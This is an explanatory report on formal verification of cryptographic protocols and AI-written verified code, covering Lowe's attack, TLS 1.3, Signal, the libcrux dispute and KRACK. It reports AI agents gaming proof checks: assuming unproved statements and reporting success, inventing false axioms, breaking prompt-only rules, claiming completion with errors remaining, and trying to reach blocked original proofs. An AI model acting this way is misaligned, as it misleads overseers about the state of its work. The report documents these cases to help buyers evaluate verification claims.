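| No answer | Nothing | Whether the goal holds |

A proof from either tool covers any number of runs, participants and messages. This matters because, as Barbosa and colleagues note, some protocols are secure for a certain number of simultaneous runs and insecure beyond it. However, the general problem is undecidable when these numbers are unlimited, so no program can give the right answer for every protocol.

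This is because a protocol can imitate any computer program. Each run carries out one step of the program and sends the encrypted result, which the attacker passes to the next run. If the final step reveals a secret, the secret leaks if and only if the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will finish. Most real protocols are far simpler, and the tools often succeed on them. But if Tamarin is still running after a weekend, the manager still doesn't know whether the protocol is secure.

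Computational tools do not assume that cryptography is perfect. CryptoVerif treats messages as strings of bits and builds the kind of game-based proof described in the previous section. The user must supply the attacker's chance of breaking each primitive, and CryptoVerif returns a bound on the attacker's chance of breaking the protocol, which also depends on how many times the protocol runs. Such a bound would show the problem with 64-bit blocks, which symbolic tools cannot detect. But Trail of Bits warns that CryptoVerif requires a deep understanding of security proofs, and Dax thinks newer computational tools such as EasyCrypt cannot yet handle the complexity of real communication protocols.

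### Three messages and a dishonest partner

In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) proposed several ways for two computers to confirm each other's identity. One uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's public key, but only the receiver has the private key that decrypts it. If the two computers, A and B, already have the right public keys, the protocol has three messages. These messages use two nonces, Na and Nb, which are random numbers that A and B generate for this run only.

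1. A sends B {Na, A}, encrypted for B.
2. B sends A {Na, Nb}, encrypted for A.
3. A sends B {Nb}, encrypted for B.

Only B can open message 1, so A concludes that B returned Na. Only A can open message 2, so B concludes that A returned Nb.

In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham, one of the protocol's designers, published a logic for this kind of reasoning, now called BAN logic. The analyst writes down what each party believes at the start and derives what each may believe after every message. Using this logic, they found that the full protocol delivered public keys without showing that the keys were current. But they concluded that the three messages would leave A and B sharing two secret numbers, which A and B could use to authenticate later messages.

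BAN logic assumes that the parties do not reveal their secrets. The computer scientist Dan Nessett objected in 1990 that a protocol could therefore pass the analysis even if it distributed keys in an obviously unsafe way. The logic's inventors replied that they had stated this assumption.

*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) describes an intruder, I, who is an ordinary user of the network. The attack begins when another user, A, chooses to contact I.

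1. A sends I {Na, A}, encrypted for I.
2. I opens it and sends B {Na, A}, encrypted for B, while posing as A.
3. B replies with {Na, Nb}, encrypted for A. I intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
4. I forwards the reply to A unchanged. A is expecting a message of this form from I.
5. A sends I {Nb}, encrypted for I, so I now knows Nb.
6. I sends B {Nb}, encrypted for B.

B now believes it has a session with A, who never contacted B. The intruder, I, knows both nonces and can keep posing as A. If B is a bank, the intruder can include the nonces in a request to move £1,000 from A's account to the intruder's.

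Seventeen years after the protocol was published, Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* showed that a computer could find the attack. FDR is a general-purpose tool that checks whether a specification allows everything a system can do. Lowe modeled A, B and the intruder, and specified that B may finish a run with A only if A has started one with B. FDR returned the attack above. It found nothing wrong in the other direction, so when A finishes a run with B, B has taken part.

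To repair the protocol, B adds its name to message 2, which becomes {B, Na, Nb}. When I forwards this message, A sees B's name where it expects I's, and stops. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol when A and B each took part once. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one. That result assumed perfect encryption, but Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved the repaired protocol secure with standard, provably secure primitives.

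Lowe's attack exists only in a model that includes a dishonest participant, because it begins when A deliberately contacts an intruder, I, without knowing that I is dishonest. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) points out that Needham and Schroeder never claimed security against a dishonest responder, but also that nobody had warned of the problem. *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols* (2023) cites the case as a reason to write down assumptions such as the responder's honesty.

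*The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* (2021) says that "one might argue that this is no attack at all", but adds that the attack also works if A contacts an honest partner whose private key someone has stolen. That makes the attack hard to dismiss, because the clinic may trust everyone with an account on its system, including the laboratory and the software supplier, but it can't assume that their keys will never be stolen.

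### Goals and grades of authentication

"The two sites authenticate each other" can mean several things. Lowe sorted these meanings into grades in 1997, and *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the grades to test AI-written models. In the table, the clinic's branch has just finished a run that it believes was with the main office.

| Goal | What the branch can rely on | What can still go wrong |
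|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | The main office has run the protocol at some point | It may have been talking to someone else |
| Weak agreement | It has run the protocol, believing it was talking to the branch | The two may disagree about what they exchanged |
| Non-injective agreement | The two also agree on their roles and on the data | An attacker may replay one genuine run many times |
| Injective agreement | Each run the branch finishes matches a separate run by the main office | Someone may still read the data, unless the protocol also keeps it secret |

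The original Needham–Schroeder protocol satisfies aliveness, because B receives a reply only if A has opened message 2. It fails weak agreement, because A was running the protocol with I, not B. A tool checking only aliveness would have reported "proved" for the broken protocol. If Monday's instruction to double a dose arrives again on Thursday, it still satisfies non-injective agreement, because the main office did send it to the branch. Ruling out the repeat requires injective agreement.

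Forward secrecy is a stronger form of secrecy. If someone records the clinic's traffic this year and steals its server's long-term private key next year, the recorded notes remain secret. To test for it, the user adds to the model a rule that gives the attacker the private key, then states the goal that the attacker can learn a session's key only if the private key leaked before that session. If the user forgets the rule, the attacker in the model never obtains the private key, and a "proved" verdict on forward secrecy establishes only ordinary secrecy.

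Proof Ladders, an online tutorial, shows that a tool's verdict can depend on which parties the model allows to be dishonest. In its example, a client agrees on a key with a server, and the goal is that the client accepts a key only if the server took part. In the tutorial's initial Tamarin model, every server is honest and the goal holds. In its initial ProVerif model, the attacker may choose which server's key the client relies on, and the goal fails because the attacker can act as the server. No protocol could meet the goal in that form. The tutorial fixes the ProVerif model by marking the keys of honest servers and requiring the goal only for those keys.

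The manager can contribute to this step by explaining who has accounts, which laptops leave the building and how long notes must stay secret. A specialist then has to turn this information into rules and goals.

### "Verified" for the wrong reason

Most authentication goals have the form "whenever a client accepts a key, a server took part". If no client ever accepts a key, the statement is true and the tool proves it. Proof Ladders gives a realistic example in which a typing error swaps two values on the server's side, so every signature check fails and no session ever finishes. The model then satisfies every goal of this kind, even though the protocol it describes does not work.

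The usual safeguard is to have the tool find one ordinary run in which both sides finish, which the manager can check for without reading the model. The report should include that run alongside the proofs. If the tool could not find one, the proofs don't show that the design is secure.

The tool cannot check a goal that nobody wrote. If the AI lists six secrecy goals and leaves out authentication, the tool can still report that all six were proved. The number of proved goals, like the number of verified theorems in a Lean file, is therefore little evidence that the important properties were checked.

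The formal model may also describe a different protocol from the one in the written design. In *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) had language models turn written descriptions into structured summaries for people to review before a tool checked them. In one description, a server sends its certificate in the same flight (batch of messages) as its first reply. The language model put both into one unencrypted message, although the certificate should have followed in a separate, encrypted message. Tamarin could not have found this mistake, because it checks the goals against the formal model and does not take the description as input.

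The program may differ from the model. *AutoTam* (2026) addresses this by generating the Tamarin model from a program the developer writes in a special language, with a proof that suitable results about the model also hold for the program. Its version of WireGuard, a widely used protocol for private network connections, can talk to existing WireGuard software. For an ordinary program, someone has to compare the code with the model by hand. Even a faithful model can leave out behavior that matters, as happened with the Wi-Fi handshake.

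### What the tools have found

The designers of TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, invited researchers to analyze it before it was finished. Cas Cremers and three colleagues modeled the tenth draft in Tamarin and proved that it met its main goals. They then added a proposed feature that let a client identify itself later in a connection, and found an attack. Like Lowe's, it begins when the victim willingly contacts the attacker. If a client connected to a dishonest server, the server could obtain a signature from the client and use it to pose as the client elsewhere. The designers changed what the client signs to prevent this.

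In 2017, a larger analysis of draft 21 proved most of the intended properties. It also showed that the client and the server could disagree about whether the server had accepted the client's identity. Barbosa and colleagues say analyses like this were influential in developing the final standard, published in 2018.

In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on TLS 1.3 that the earlier proofs had not covered. Two devices that share a secret key in advance can use it to set up a TLS 1.3 connection. If each device can act as either client or server, an attacker can send a device's own messages back to it, so that it connects to itself instead of the other device without detecting the error. The earlier analyses had assumed fixed roles. Lowe had already asked, in his work on Needham–Schroeder, what would happen if one participant could act as both initiator and responder.

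In 2023 the messaging program Signal introduced PQXDH, a method for protecting new conversations against future quantum computers. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Charlie Jacomme, Franziskus Kiefer and Rolfe Schmidt modeled it in ProVerif and CryptoVerif and found two weaknesses in the written specification. The specification did not rule out confusion between an ordinary public key and a post-quantum one. An attacker who had compromised one of a user's post-quantum keys might have been able to affect a conversation that relied on a different key.

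Neither weakness affected Signal's own program, because it labeled the two types of key differently and because Kyber, its post-quantum method, mixes the receiver's public key into the secret it produces. But the usual definition of security for such methods does not require that mixing, so another program could have followed the specification, used a method that met the definition, and still been vulnerable. Signal revised the specification, and the researchers proved that the revised protocol meets its main goals.

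Dax and several colleagues built more detailed symbolic models to find attacks of this kind. An ideal hash function never gives two different files the same fingerprint, but researchers have produced pairs of files that share one under MD5 and SHA-1, two older, once widely used functions. In the detailed models, the user can let the attacker exploit weaknesses like this one and run Tamarin again. The same approach works for authenticated encryption. With some common methods, a person who knows two keys can make one encrypted message that decrypts to different text under each key, which the idealized model treats as impossible.

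Analysis with these models automatically rediscovered known attacks and found new ones. The models still cover only weaknesses that somebody has described, so they would not have revealed the flaw that broke SIKE. They also give the user more to decide. For example, a specialist has to know whether the protocol depends on an encrypted message decrypting under only one key.

Other attacks come from how the parts of a protocol interact. SPDM is an industry standard that lets components inside a computer check each other's identity and software. Its long specification has no complete diagram of the steps, so Dax and colleagues had to work them out by hand. They first modeled parts of the protocol, then built up to one of the largest Tamarin models so far. In that model, the tool found a way to defeat mutual authentication. The attack worked on the standard's reference program and received a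 severity score of 9.0 out of 10, and the designers adopted a fix.

The tools often take too long to analyze large models. Trail of Bits therefore suggests dividing a protocol into smaller parts, but acknowledges that this limits what the attacker can do in the analysis. The SPDM attack involved switching between modes of the protocol, so a separate proof for each mode could have missed it. If the clinic's AI reports that it verified registration, login and messaging separately, an expert should ask whether anyone has analyzed them together.

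### Models written by AI

The main obstacle for most people has been writing the formal model of the protocol. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 700 problems in the languages of seven verification tools. The problems involved explaining a formal model, writing one from a description, completing one, translating one for another tool, or correcting mistakes in one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 48.7 out of 100. When it had to write a whole formal model from a description, the tools could analyze only 15 percent of the files it produced.

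Those figures understate what AI can do now, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. In June 2026, Li, Cai and colleagues used GPT-5.5, which has since been replaced, to model 18 protocols, with a person reviewing its structured summaries. Tamarin accepted all 18 models, and 14 of them gave the expected results for every goal. Only one of the models written by the older GPT-4o did so.

Reviewers accepted 99.96 percent of the entries GPT-5.5 wrote in its summaries, but the finished models contained only about half of the checks found in models written by experts, such as testing a signature before trusting a message. A reviewer who approves each entry may not notice that one is missing.

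GPT-5.5's model of Needham–Schroeder included the three encrypted messages but handled dishonest participants differently from the experts' version. Its model of SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, left out the step in which the user proves their identity. It also treated values the server had created as if they came from the other side. Tamarin accepted both models and returned the expected results. Li, Cai and colleagues conclude that such models are useful as drafts but cannot replace the experts' versions.

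Xiao and colleagues removed the human reviewer. They gave AI agents ten protocol descriptions and 139 altered versions, 38 of which contained a deliberate security flaw. In their own system, MASTA, one agent writes the protocol rules, another writes the goals, and a third reads Tamarin's results and sends work back for correction. The table shows average scores across the ten protocols.

| System | Goals matching the experts' | Agreement with the experts' verdicts (0 to 1) | Planted flaws detected |
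|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 59% | 0.53 | 96% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 64% | 0.59 | 75% |
| OpenCode with Qwen 3.5-plus | 43% | 0.53 | 87% |
| MASTA with Qwen 3.5-plus | 70% | 0.57 | 100% |

The last column counts a flaw as detected if Tamarin reports an attack on a relevant goal, whatever the reason, so a badly written model that failed every goal would also score 100 percent. The other columns suggest that this is a practical problem. Even the best system, which had a template to follow, wrote three in ten goals differently from the experts. The agreement score also deducts points when a proof is much shorter than the experts', since that can mean the modeled protocol never really runs.

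The benchmark was also easier than the clinic's situation in some ways. Each agent received a full description in the style of an internet standard. Xiao and colleagues kept only protocols that Tamarin could analyze within ten minutes. Some of these were well-known designs whose Tamarin models the AI may have seen in training. The clinic's protocol began as a one-sentence request, and no expert has written a model of it to compare against.

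An AI-written model can still be useful. MASTA took an average of 21 minutes per task, and a specialist can follow a reported attack message by message and try it against the real program. A "proved" verdict takes more work to confirm. If the same AI wrote the protocol, the model and the goals, it may have made the same mistake in all three, such as assuming that everyone with an account is honest. The manager should ask for the model file, the successful run and a plain list of what the attacker may steal or corrupt, so that a specialist can check the assumptions before spending time on the proofs.

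## Checking code that comes with machine-checked proofs

A verified protocol still has to be turned into a program, which the clinic will run. *CIPHER* shows that asking an AI to write that program securely helps little. The benchmark has 150 programming tasks, each worded in three ways. The neutral version only describes the task, such as encrypting a message and storing it. The insecure version adds the kind of bad advice real requesters give, such as turning off a certificate check for compatibility. The secure version asks for good practice and forbids known mistakes. Seven models each wrote five programs for every version.

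Across the seven models, 76.9 percent of the programs written from insecure prompts had at least one flaw, compared with 74.2 percent for neutral prompts and 71.7 percent for secure ones. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 77 percent with insecure prompts to 64 percent with secure ones, but the rate for GPT-5.1 Codex, a version for programmers, rose from 65 percent to 74 percent.

The models often avoided the flaw named in the secure prompt but left others in place, and the clinic manager doesn't know which flaws to name. A model told not to reuse a starting value might write code that generates a fresh one each time but never checks whether anyone has altered the message.

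Another AI model, GPT-4o, counted the flaws, with about 86 percent accuracy on a sample that people checked. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Asking for several programs would not solve the manager's problem. If 72 percent of programs contain flaws and the attempts are independent, five attempts produce at least one clean program about 81 percent of the time, but the manager can't tell which programs are clean.

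### Contracts, obligations and axioms

The AI can also deliver a program with machine-checked proofs about the code itself. Suppose the clinic's program numbers each note, and its encryption is secure only if it never uses the same number twice with one key. AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, has this requirement. The program stores the latest number, n, in 32 bits, so n can be at most 4,294,967,295. Adding 1 to that either stops the program or resets n to 0, depending on the compiler settings.

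To prove things about the routine that moves to the next number, someone first writes a contract for it:

- precondition (what must be true when the routine starts): n < 4,294,967,295
- postcondition (what will be true when it finishes): new n = old n + 1

A verification tool turns the code and the contract into proof obligations, which are statements it must prove before accepting the program. Here it must prove that n + 1 fits in 32 bits, that the routine produces n + 1, and that every part of the program that uses the routine makes sure n is below the maximum. An automatic solver tries to prove each statement for all 4.3 billion values of n, whereas a test covers only the values somebody tried. If the program never checks n before sending a note, the last proof fails, and the tool can often supply a value of n for which the statement is false.

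Many projects prove only the absence of run-time errors, meaning that no number overflows and the program never reads outside its own memory or uses a value that nobody has set. A routine that always returned 0 would pass these checks, and the clinic would encrypt every note with the same number. Ruling this out requires a proof of functional correctness, which means that the code computes what the postcondition states. Even that proof covers only what is in the contract. The contract above does not forbid the program from going back to 0 whenever somebody restarts the computer, which would make numbers repeat.

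Axioms also need checking. They are useful for facts established elsewhere, such as what a processor instruction does. But an axiom stating that n never reaches the maximum would remove the failing obligation and leave the fault in the program. An axiom that contradicts the code is worse, because any statement follows from a contradiction, so the tool will approve whatever comes next.

### A proved program that could not talk to OpenSSH

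*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proofs. The agents produced ciphers, post-quantum methods and programs for internet protocols such as TLS 1.3 and SSH. GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8, both since replaced, wrote the code, the contracts and the proofs. Tobias Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, gave directions and reviewed the results but wrote none of it. The tool GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations in the collection.

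The SSH program accounted for 1,190 of them, and it was wrong. Once two computers have set up an SSH connection, each makes its encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order:

- the standard: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session identifier)
- the agent's program: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session identifier)

K is the secret that the two computers share, H is a fingerprint of their opening exchange, X is a letter showing which key to make, and ‖ means "followed by". The agent had swapped H and X. The opening exchange succeeded because it depends only on H, but the first encrypted message failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, an independent and widely used SSH program.

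Every proof obligation passed because no contract specified the order of the items. If the clinic had run the agent's program at both sites, both would have made the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked. The swap probably would not have helped an eavesdropper, since the keys still depend on K, but a more serious mistake in the same place could also have passed the proofs.

FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The proofs passed, and so did the smallest size's known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published correct outputs. The tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

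| Check | What it caught in the study | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic proof | Ruled out run-time errors everywhere, and wrong results in a few parts, such as AES and the hash functions | Anything the contracts do not mention |
| Known-answer tests | The FrodoKEM mistake | Inputs with no published answer |
| Tests against independent programs | The swapped SSH items | Weaknesses that both programs share |
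| Timing tools | No particular fault, but the agent's code had to pass them | Leaks that the tools do not trigger |
| Human review | Shortcuts that the agent took in its proofs | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

For the protocol programs and the post-quantum methods, Philipp proved only the absence of run-time errors, not that any of the protocols is secure. The total of 49,280 obligations doesn't show this. A small, human-written data-storage component, which was proved functionally correct, makes up 2 percent of the code but 10 percent of the obligations.

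Supervising the agent on FrodoKEM took about six hours, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a similar program and proof. That is a 40-fold reduction in working time, or about 20-fold after counting the time spent on review and on preparing the agent's instructions. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative.

The two tests that caught these mistakes need something to compare the code with. NIST publishes correct outputs for AES, and anyone can connect an SSH program to OpenSSH. Nobody has published correct outputs for the clinic's new cipher, and no independent program uses it. The AI could supply the outputs and a second program, but Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same wrong assumption in each, so the tests still pass. Philipp suggests having separate agents work from the same standard, which is possible only if a standard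 exists.

### Proofs that rested on invented axioms

Early on, the agent took shortcuts that Philipp caught. When it could not prove some statements about ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp forbade this in the agent's instructions, and the agent then began marking sections of code as exempt from proof. He could not ban exemptions altogether because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

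*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem on a larger scale. Its system, CryptoProver, has an AI agent prove properties of existing code without changing it. The main target was Curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that Signal uses. Another team had already verified the library by hand. Sun and colleagues removed those proofs, which left 1,178 gaps for the agent to fill.

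An early version of the agent worked for 52 hours, cost $1,452 and reported that it had completed 97.1 percent of the library's proofs. Sun and colleagues then audited the whole library by hand. They found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, and 10 of those axioms were false. Another 5 proofs worked where the agent had put them but broke proofs in other modules.

One of the false axioms concerned a routine that converts a point on the curve into a string of bytes. Each point has one correct string, but the axiom had no precondition and stated, in effect, that any string is correct for any point. The agent could use it to "prove" the routine correct no matter what bytes the routine returned.

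Three rules barred the agent from changing the specification it was proving, adding axioms or breaking other modules. Software enforced the rule about the specification, and it held through all 451 rounds of work. The other two rules appeared only in the prompt, and the agent broke both.

Sun and colleagues traced the invented axioms to very long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its own accumulated work. The difficulty of the proofs was not the cause. When the researchers corrected the 11 statements and started fresh sessions, the same model proved all of them for $45. It had earlier failed to prove any of the 11 as originally written, which is reassuring because 10 of them were false.

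Sun and colleagues then turned their rules into eight software checks, called gates, that do not rely on the agent's own report of success. After each round, software compares the list of axioms with the original list, reruns the verifier on every file the agent edited, and looks for signs that the agent has tampered with the tools or copied an old proof.

With these gates and Claude Fable 5, CryptoProver completed Curve25519-dalek in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The finished library passed 2,031 checks with no errors and relied on 48 axioms, all supplied at the start. Sun and colleagues also gave the same model the same task and instructions without CryptoProver's tools and gates. The model stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported that it had finished, but five compiler errors and two failed proofs remained. The logs also showed 38 attempts to look in the project's history, where the original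 proofs would have been, but Sun and colleagues had blocked access.

The hand-made proof took three people five months, but the two efforts aren't directly comparable. Before the 11.4 hours began, people had supplied:

- the program itself;
- the contracts for its public routines;
- the definitions that the contracts use;
- a library of trusted facts and axioms;
- the order in which to prove the modules.

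The agent filled in everything between the contracts and the trusted facts. It could also write intermediate specifications, but weakening them would not make its job easier, because the fixed public contracts still had to follow from them. The clinic's AI wrote the public contracts too, so nothing is fixed in advance. Sun and colleagues point out that gates stop only the shortcuts somebody has anticipated, and that their result does not show that the contracts require the right things.

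### Moving the boundary

Every verified program has a verification boundary, the line between the parts that machine-checked proofs cover and the parts people trust without them. In Philipp's study, the proofs did not cover the source of random numbers, the network code, or the compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions for the processor. A mistake in the compiler could make a program behave incorrectly even if its code had been proved correct.

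Chaudhuri and colleagues at Google DeepMind verified part of Signal without having to trust the compiler. They proved their theorems about the compiled machine code, using a formal description of what each processor instruction does. Unlike Philipp's, their proofs connect the running code to security goals such as forward secrecy. According to the company's account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, experts reviewed every specification, and AI agents then flagged about 1 percent of the code for a second look.

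The proofs leave out much of Signal. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), they cover a small test program that sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages, but they exclude key generation. They would therefore not reveal predictable keys like those made by the clinic's date-based program. To test whether its specifications could detect real mistakes, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into the program, and the system proved that each one violated a security theorem.

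Verified Garbage (2026) is a cryptography library by experienced maintainers of widely used libraries, who call it an experiment. AI wrote all of it in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. Proofs checked in Lean show that the code gives correct results and runs in constant time, meaning that its running time does not depend on secrets. Philipp could only test for constant-time execution, and CryptoProver left it out. AI also wrote the specifications. People reviewed them, and the maintainers insist on this review.

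### The libcrux dispute

People who write verified software by hand can also disagree about where the boundary is. The company Cryspen publishes two free cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Many parts of libcrux have machine-checked proofs, and Signal includes code from both libraries.

In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026), cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's firm, announced that it had found vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. It had sent Cryspen four proposed fixes over the previous two days. Symbolic Software says Cryspen closed all four, blocked the firm from its code repositories, called the disclosures "irresponsible" and later applied the fixes without credit.

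One of the vulnerabilities was the counter problem described above. The program hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter, which went back to zero without warning in the released version. With AES-GCM, reusing a number lets an attacker forge messages.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux so far. He acknowledged two bugs outside that code, one of which he had introduced himself in code that his test machines never ran. He also asked reviewers to report vulnerabilities privately by email and to be patient while Cryspen investigates.

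Bhargavan argues that verification rules out whole classes of mistakes, such as reading outside memory or losing a digit in a long calculation, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. His main evidence is HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. It has about 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, the team twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, which is about 1 percent of the total. Bhargavan gives no exact counts, but if verification did nothing, most of the bugs should have been in the other 99 percent.

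Kobeissi replied the same day. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen) describes two errors in libcrux's specification of ML-KEM and one false statement in a proof. The statement was that certain numbers always fit in one bit, but they range from 0 to 4,095.

One of the specification errors is easy to follow. ML-KEM shortens some numbers before sending them, and the receiver expands them again by multiplying by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor and then drops the remainder:

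- the standard: (3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ
- the specification: (3329 × y + 1664) / 2ᵈ

The number 1,664 belongs in the shortening step, which divides by 3,329. With d = 1, expanding 0 should give 0, but the specification gives 832.

Libcrux's program used the right formula, so this error put nobody's messages at risk. Completing the proof would have exposed the difference between the program and the specification. But according to Symbolic Software, the standard build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, and no automated process ever turned on the checks for the slowest modules. Cryspen's documentation listed the modules as fully verified.

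The dispute depends on what "verified code" means. If it means code that runs, the three errors do not contradict Bhargavan's statement, because the code was right in each case. If it means code whose proofs a machine has checked, some of the modules that Cryspen listed as verified did not qualify. Bhargavan had written that every proposed change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, which is hard to reconcile with the build settings Kobeissi describes. This matters to a buyer even though the code was right, because a later change could introduce a real bug without making any proof fail.

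Kobeissi kept adding to the list, and the latest revision of *Verification Theatre* (2026), from June, reports thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine are in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four are in specifications and proofs: the three errors in ML-KEM and a wrong definition of multiplication in ML-DSA, NIST's post-quantum signature standard. The wrong definition undermines proofs that relied on it as an axiom.

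Some of the trouble came from processor-specific code. Libraries often contain several versions of the same routine for different processors. RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) gives a severity score of 8.2 out of 10 to a fault in how libcrux checked ML-DSA signatures on some PC processors. On 29 November, RustSec listed an arithmetic bug in the version of Curve25519-dalek for processors with a newer set of instructions. CryptoProver verified a library's ChaCha20 code in 15 minutes for $4.14, but it did not verify the faster versions for particular processors, only the general one. A buyer therefore has to ask whether a proof covers the version their own computers will run.

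In April, Kobeissi examined hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's code into a form a prover can check. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* presents five programs written so that the proof misses something that matters for security. Three passed full verification. In one, the proof relied on an overflow stopping the program, but the released version would continue with a wrong number. The programs were demonstrations, not faults in libcrux, and Kobeissi accepts that hax verifies what it claims to verify for simple calculations with fixed limits.

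Cryspen's later release notes for hpke-rs, which Wiz's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* reproduces, credit Kobeissi with first reporting the counter problem. The notes concern hpke-rs and do not affect the argument about libcrux's proofs.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Cryspen has customers for its verified software. Symbolic Software does cryptographic audits and has released hpke-ng, a free competitor to hpke-rs that it advertises as faster in 43 of 62 benchmarks. But the code and build settings are public, so an expert can check the technical claims without trusting either company. The accounts of who behaved badly are harder to check, and a buyer doesn't need to decide between them.

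Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The developers managed these failures differently, through measures such as documenting what the proofs cover and running the proofs automatically.

### What a buyer should ask

The word "verified" meant something different in almost every one of these projects. The table compares three of them on the points that mattered.

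| Question | Philipp's SSH program | CryptoProver and Curve25519-dalek | DeepMind and Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the tool prove? | No run-time errors | Public routines do what their contracts state | The compiled test program meets its security goals |
| Who wrote the specification? | The AI, with human review | People wrote the public contracts | AI and people together, with experts reviewing all of it |
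| What did it accept without proof? | No mathematical axioms, but the tools and the code outside the proof | 48 axioms and a library of trusted facts | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, and the strength of the primitives |
| Which parts were outside? | The order of items in the keys, random numbers, network code and the compiler | Timing, and whether the contracts ask for the right things | Key generation and most of the rest of Signal's library |

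The clinic manager can ask the AI or a supplier the same questions and should expect equally specific answers. "Functional correctness of the encryption routine against NIST's AES standard" is a useful answer because an expert can compare the specification with the standard, while "formally verified to the highest level" is too vague to check this way.

Some of the answers can be checked without a cryptography expert. The clinic's IT contractor can rerun all the proofs from scratch, with nothing skipped, and have the tool list every axiom and exempt section. Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, describes a tool called VeriLib that shows each unproved step and axiom with the reason for trusting it. A layperson can recognize an unexpectedly long list as a warning. A specialist still has to judge whether the axioms are true and the specification is complete.

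The manager can also ask for the test that the DeepMind team used. Somebody other than the AI puts a known mistake, such as a message counter that returns to zero, into a copy of the program and runs the proofs again. If the proofs still pass, the specification does not cover that mistake. If they fail, they at least depend on the code, but they may still miss other mistakes.

The answers also apply to only one version of the program. Bhargavan warns that verified code may lose its guarantees when someone modifies it. If the manager asks the AI for a small improvement, the contractor has to rerun every proof on the new version and check that the specification and the list of axioms have not changed.

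## Designs that passed proof or certification and failed in use

A design can pass every check so far and still fail in use. Researchers have broken several products that millions of people relied on and that already had a published proof or an official certificate. The best documented example is the encryption that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017.

### How a repeated message broke Wi-Fi

WPA2 is the Wi-Fi security protocol that followed WEP and a stopgap called WPA. When a laptop joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, the box that provides the network:

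1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The laptop sends a random number of its own. Both sides can now calculate a session key from the two numbers and a secret they already share, such as one based on the Wi-Fi password.
3. The access point confirms that it has the key.
4. The laptop confirms too, and installs the key, which means that it starts encrypting with it.

The access point installs the key when message 4 arrives.

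Engineers introduced Wi-Fi's four-way handshake in 2003. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved it correct, and the encryption that follows it already had its own proof. Apart from password guessing, nobody published an attack on the handshake until 2017, when *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef) showed that someone within radio range could read traffic without learning the key, using an attack known as KRACK.

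The laptop numbers each packet it sends. As in counter mode, it combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the packet's number. This is secure as long as no number repeats under the same key.

Radio messages often get lost, so the access point resends message 3 if message 4 does not arrive. A laptop that followed the standard then reinstalled the same key, which reset its packet counter. Its next packets reused old numbers, and therefore old streams. An attacker could cause this by blocking message 4.

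Suppose the laptop encrypts two packets, m₁ and m₂, with the same stream s. The attacker records

c₁ = m₁ ⊕ s and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ s

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining the recordings cancels the stream:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An attacker who knows m₁ can now calculate m₂. Much network traffic is predictable, so finding a known packet is usually easy.

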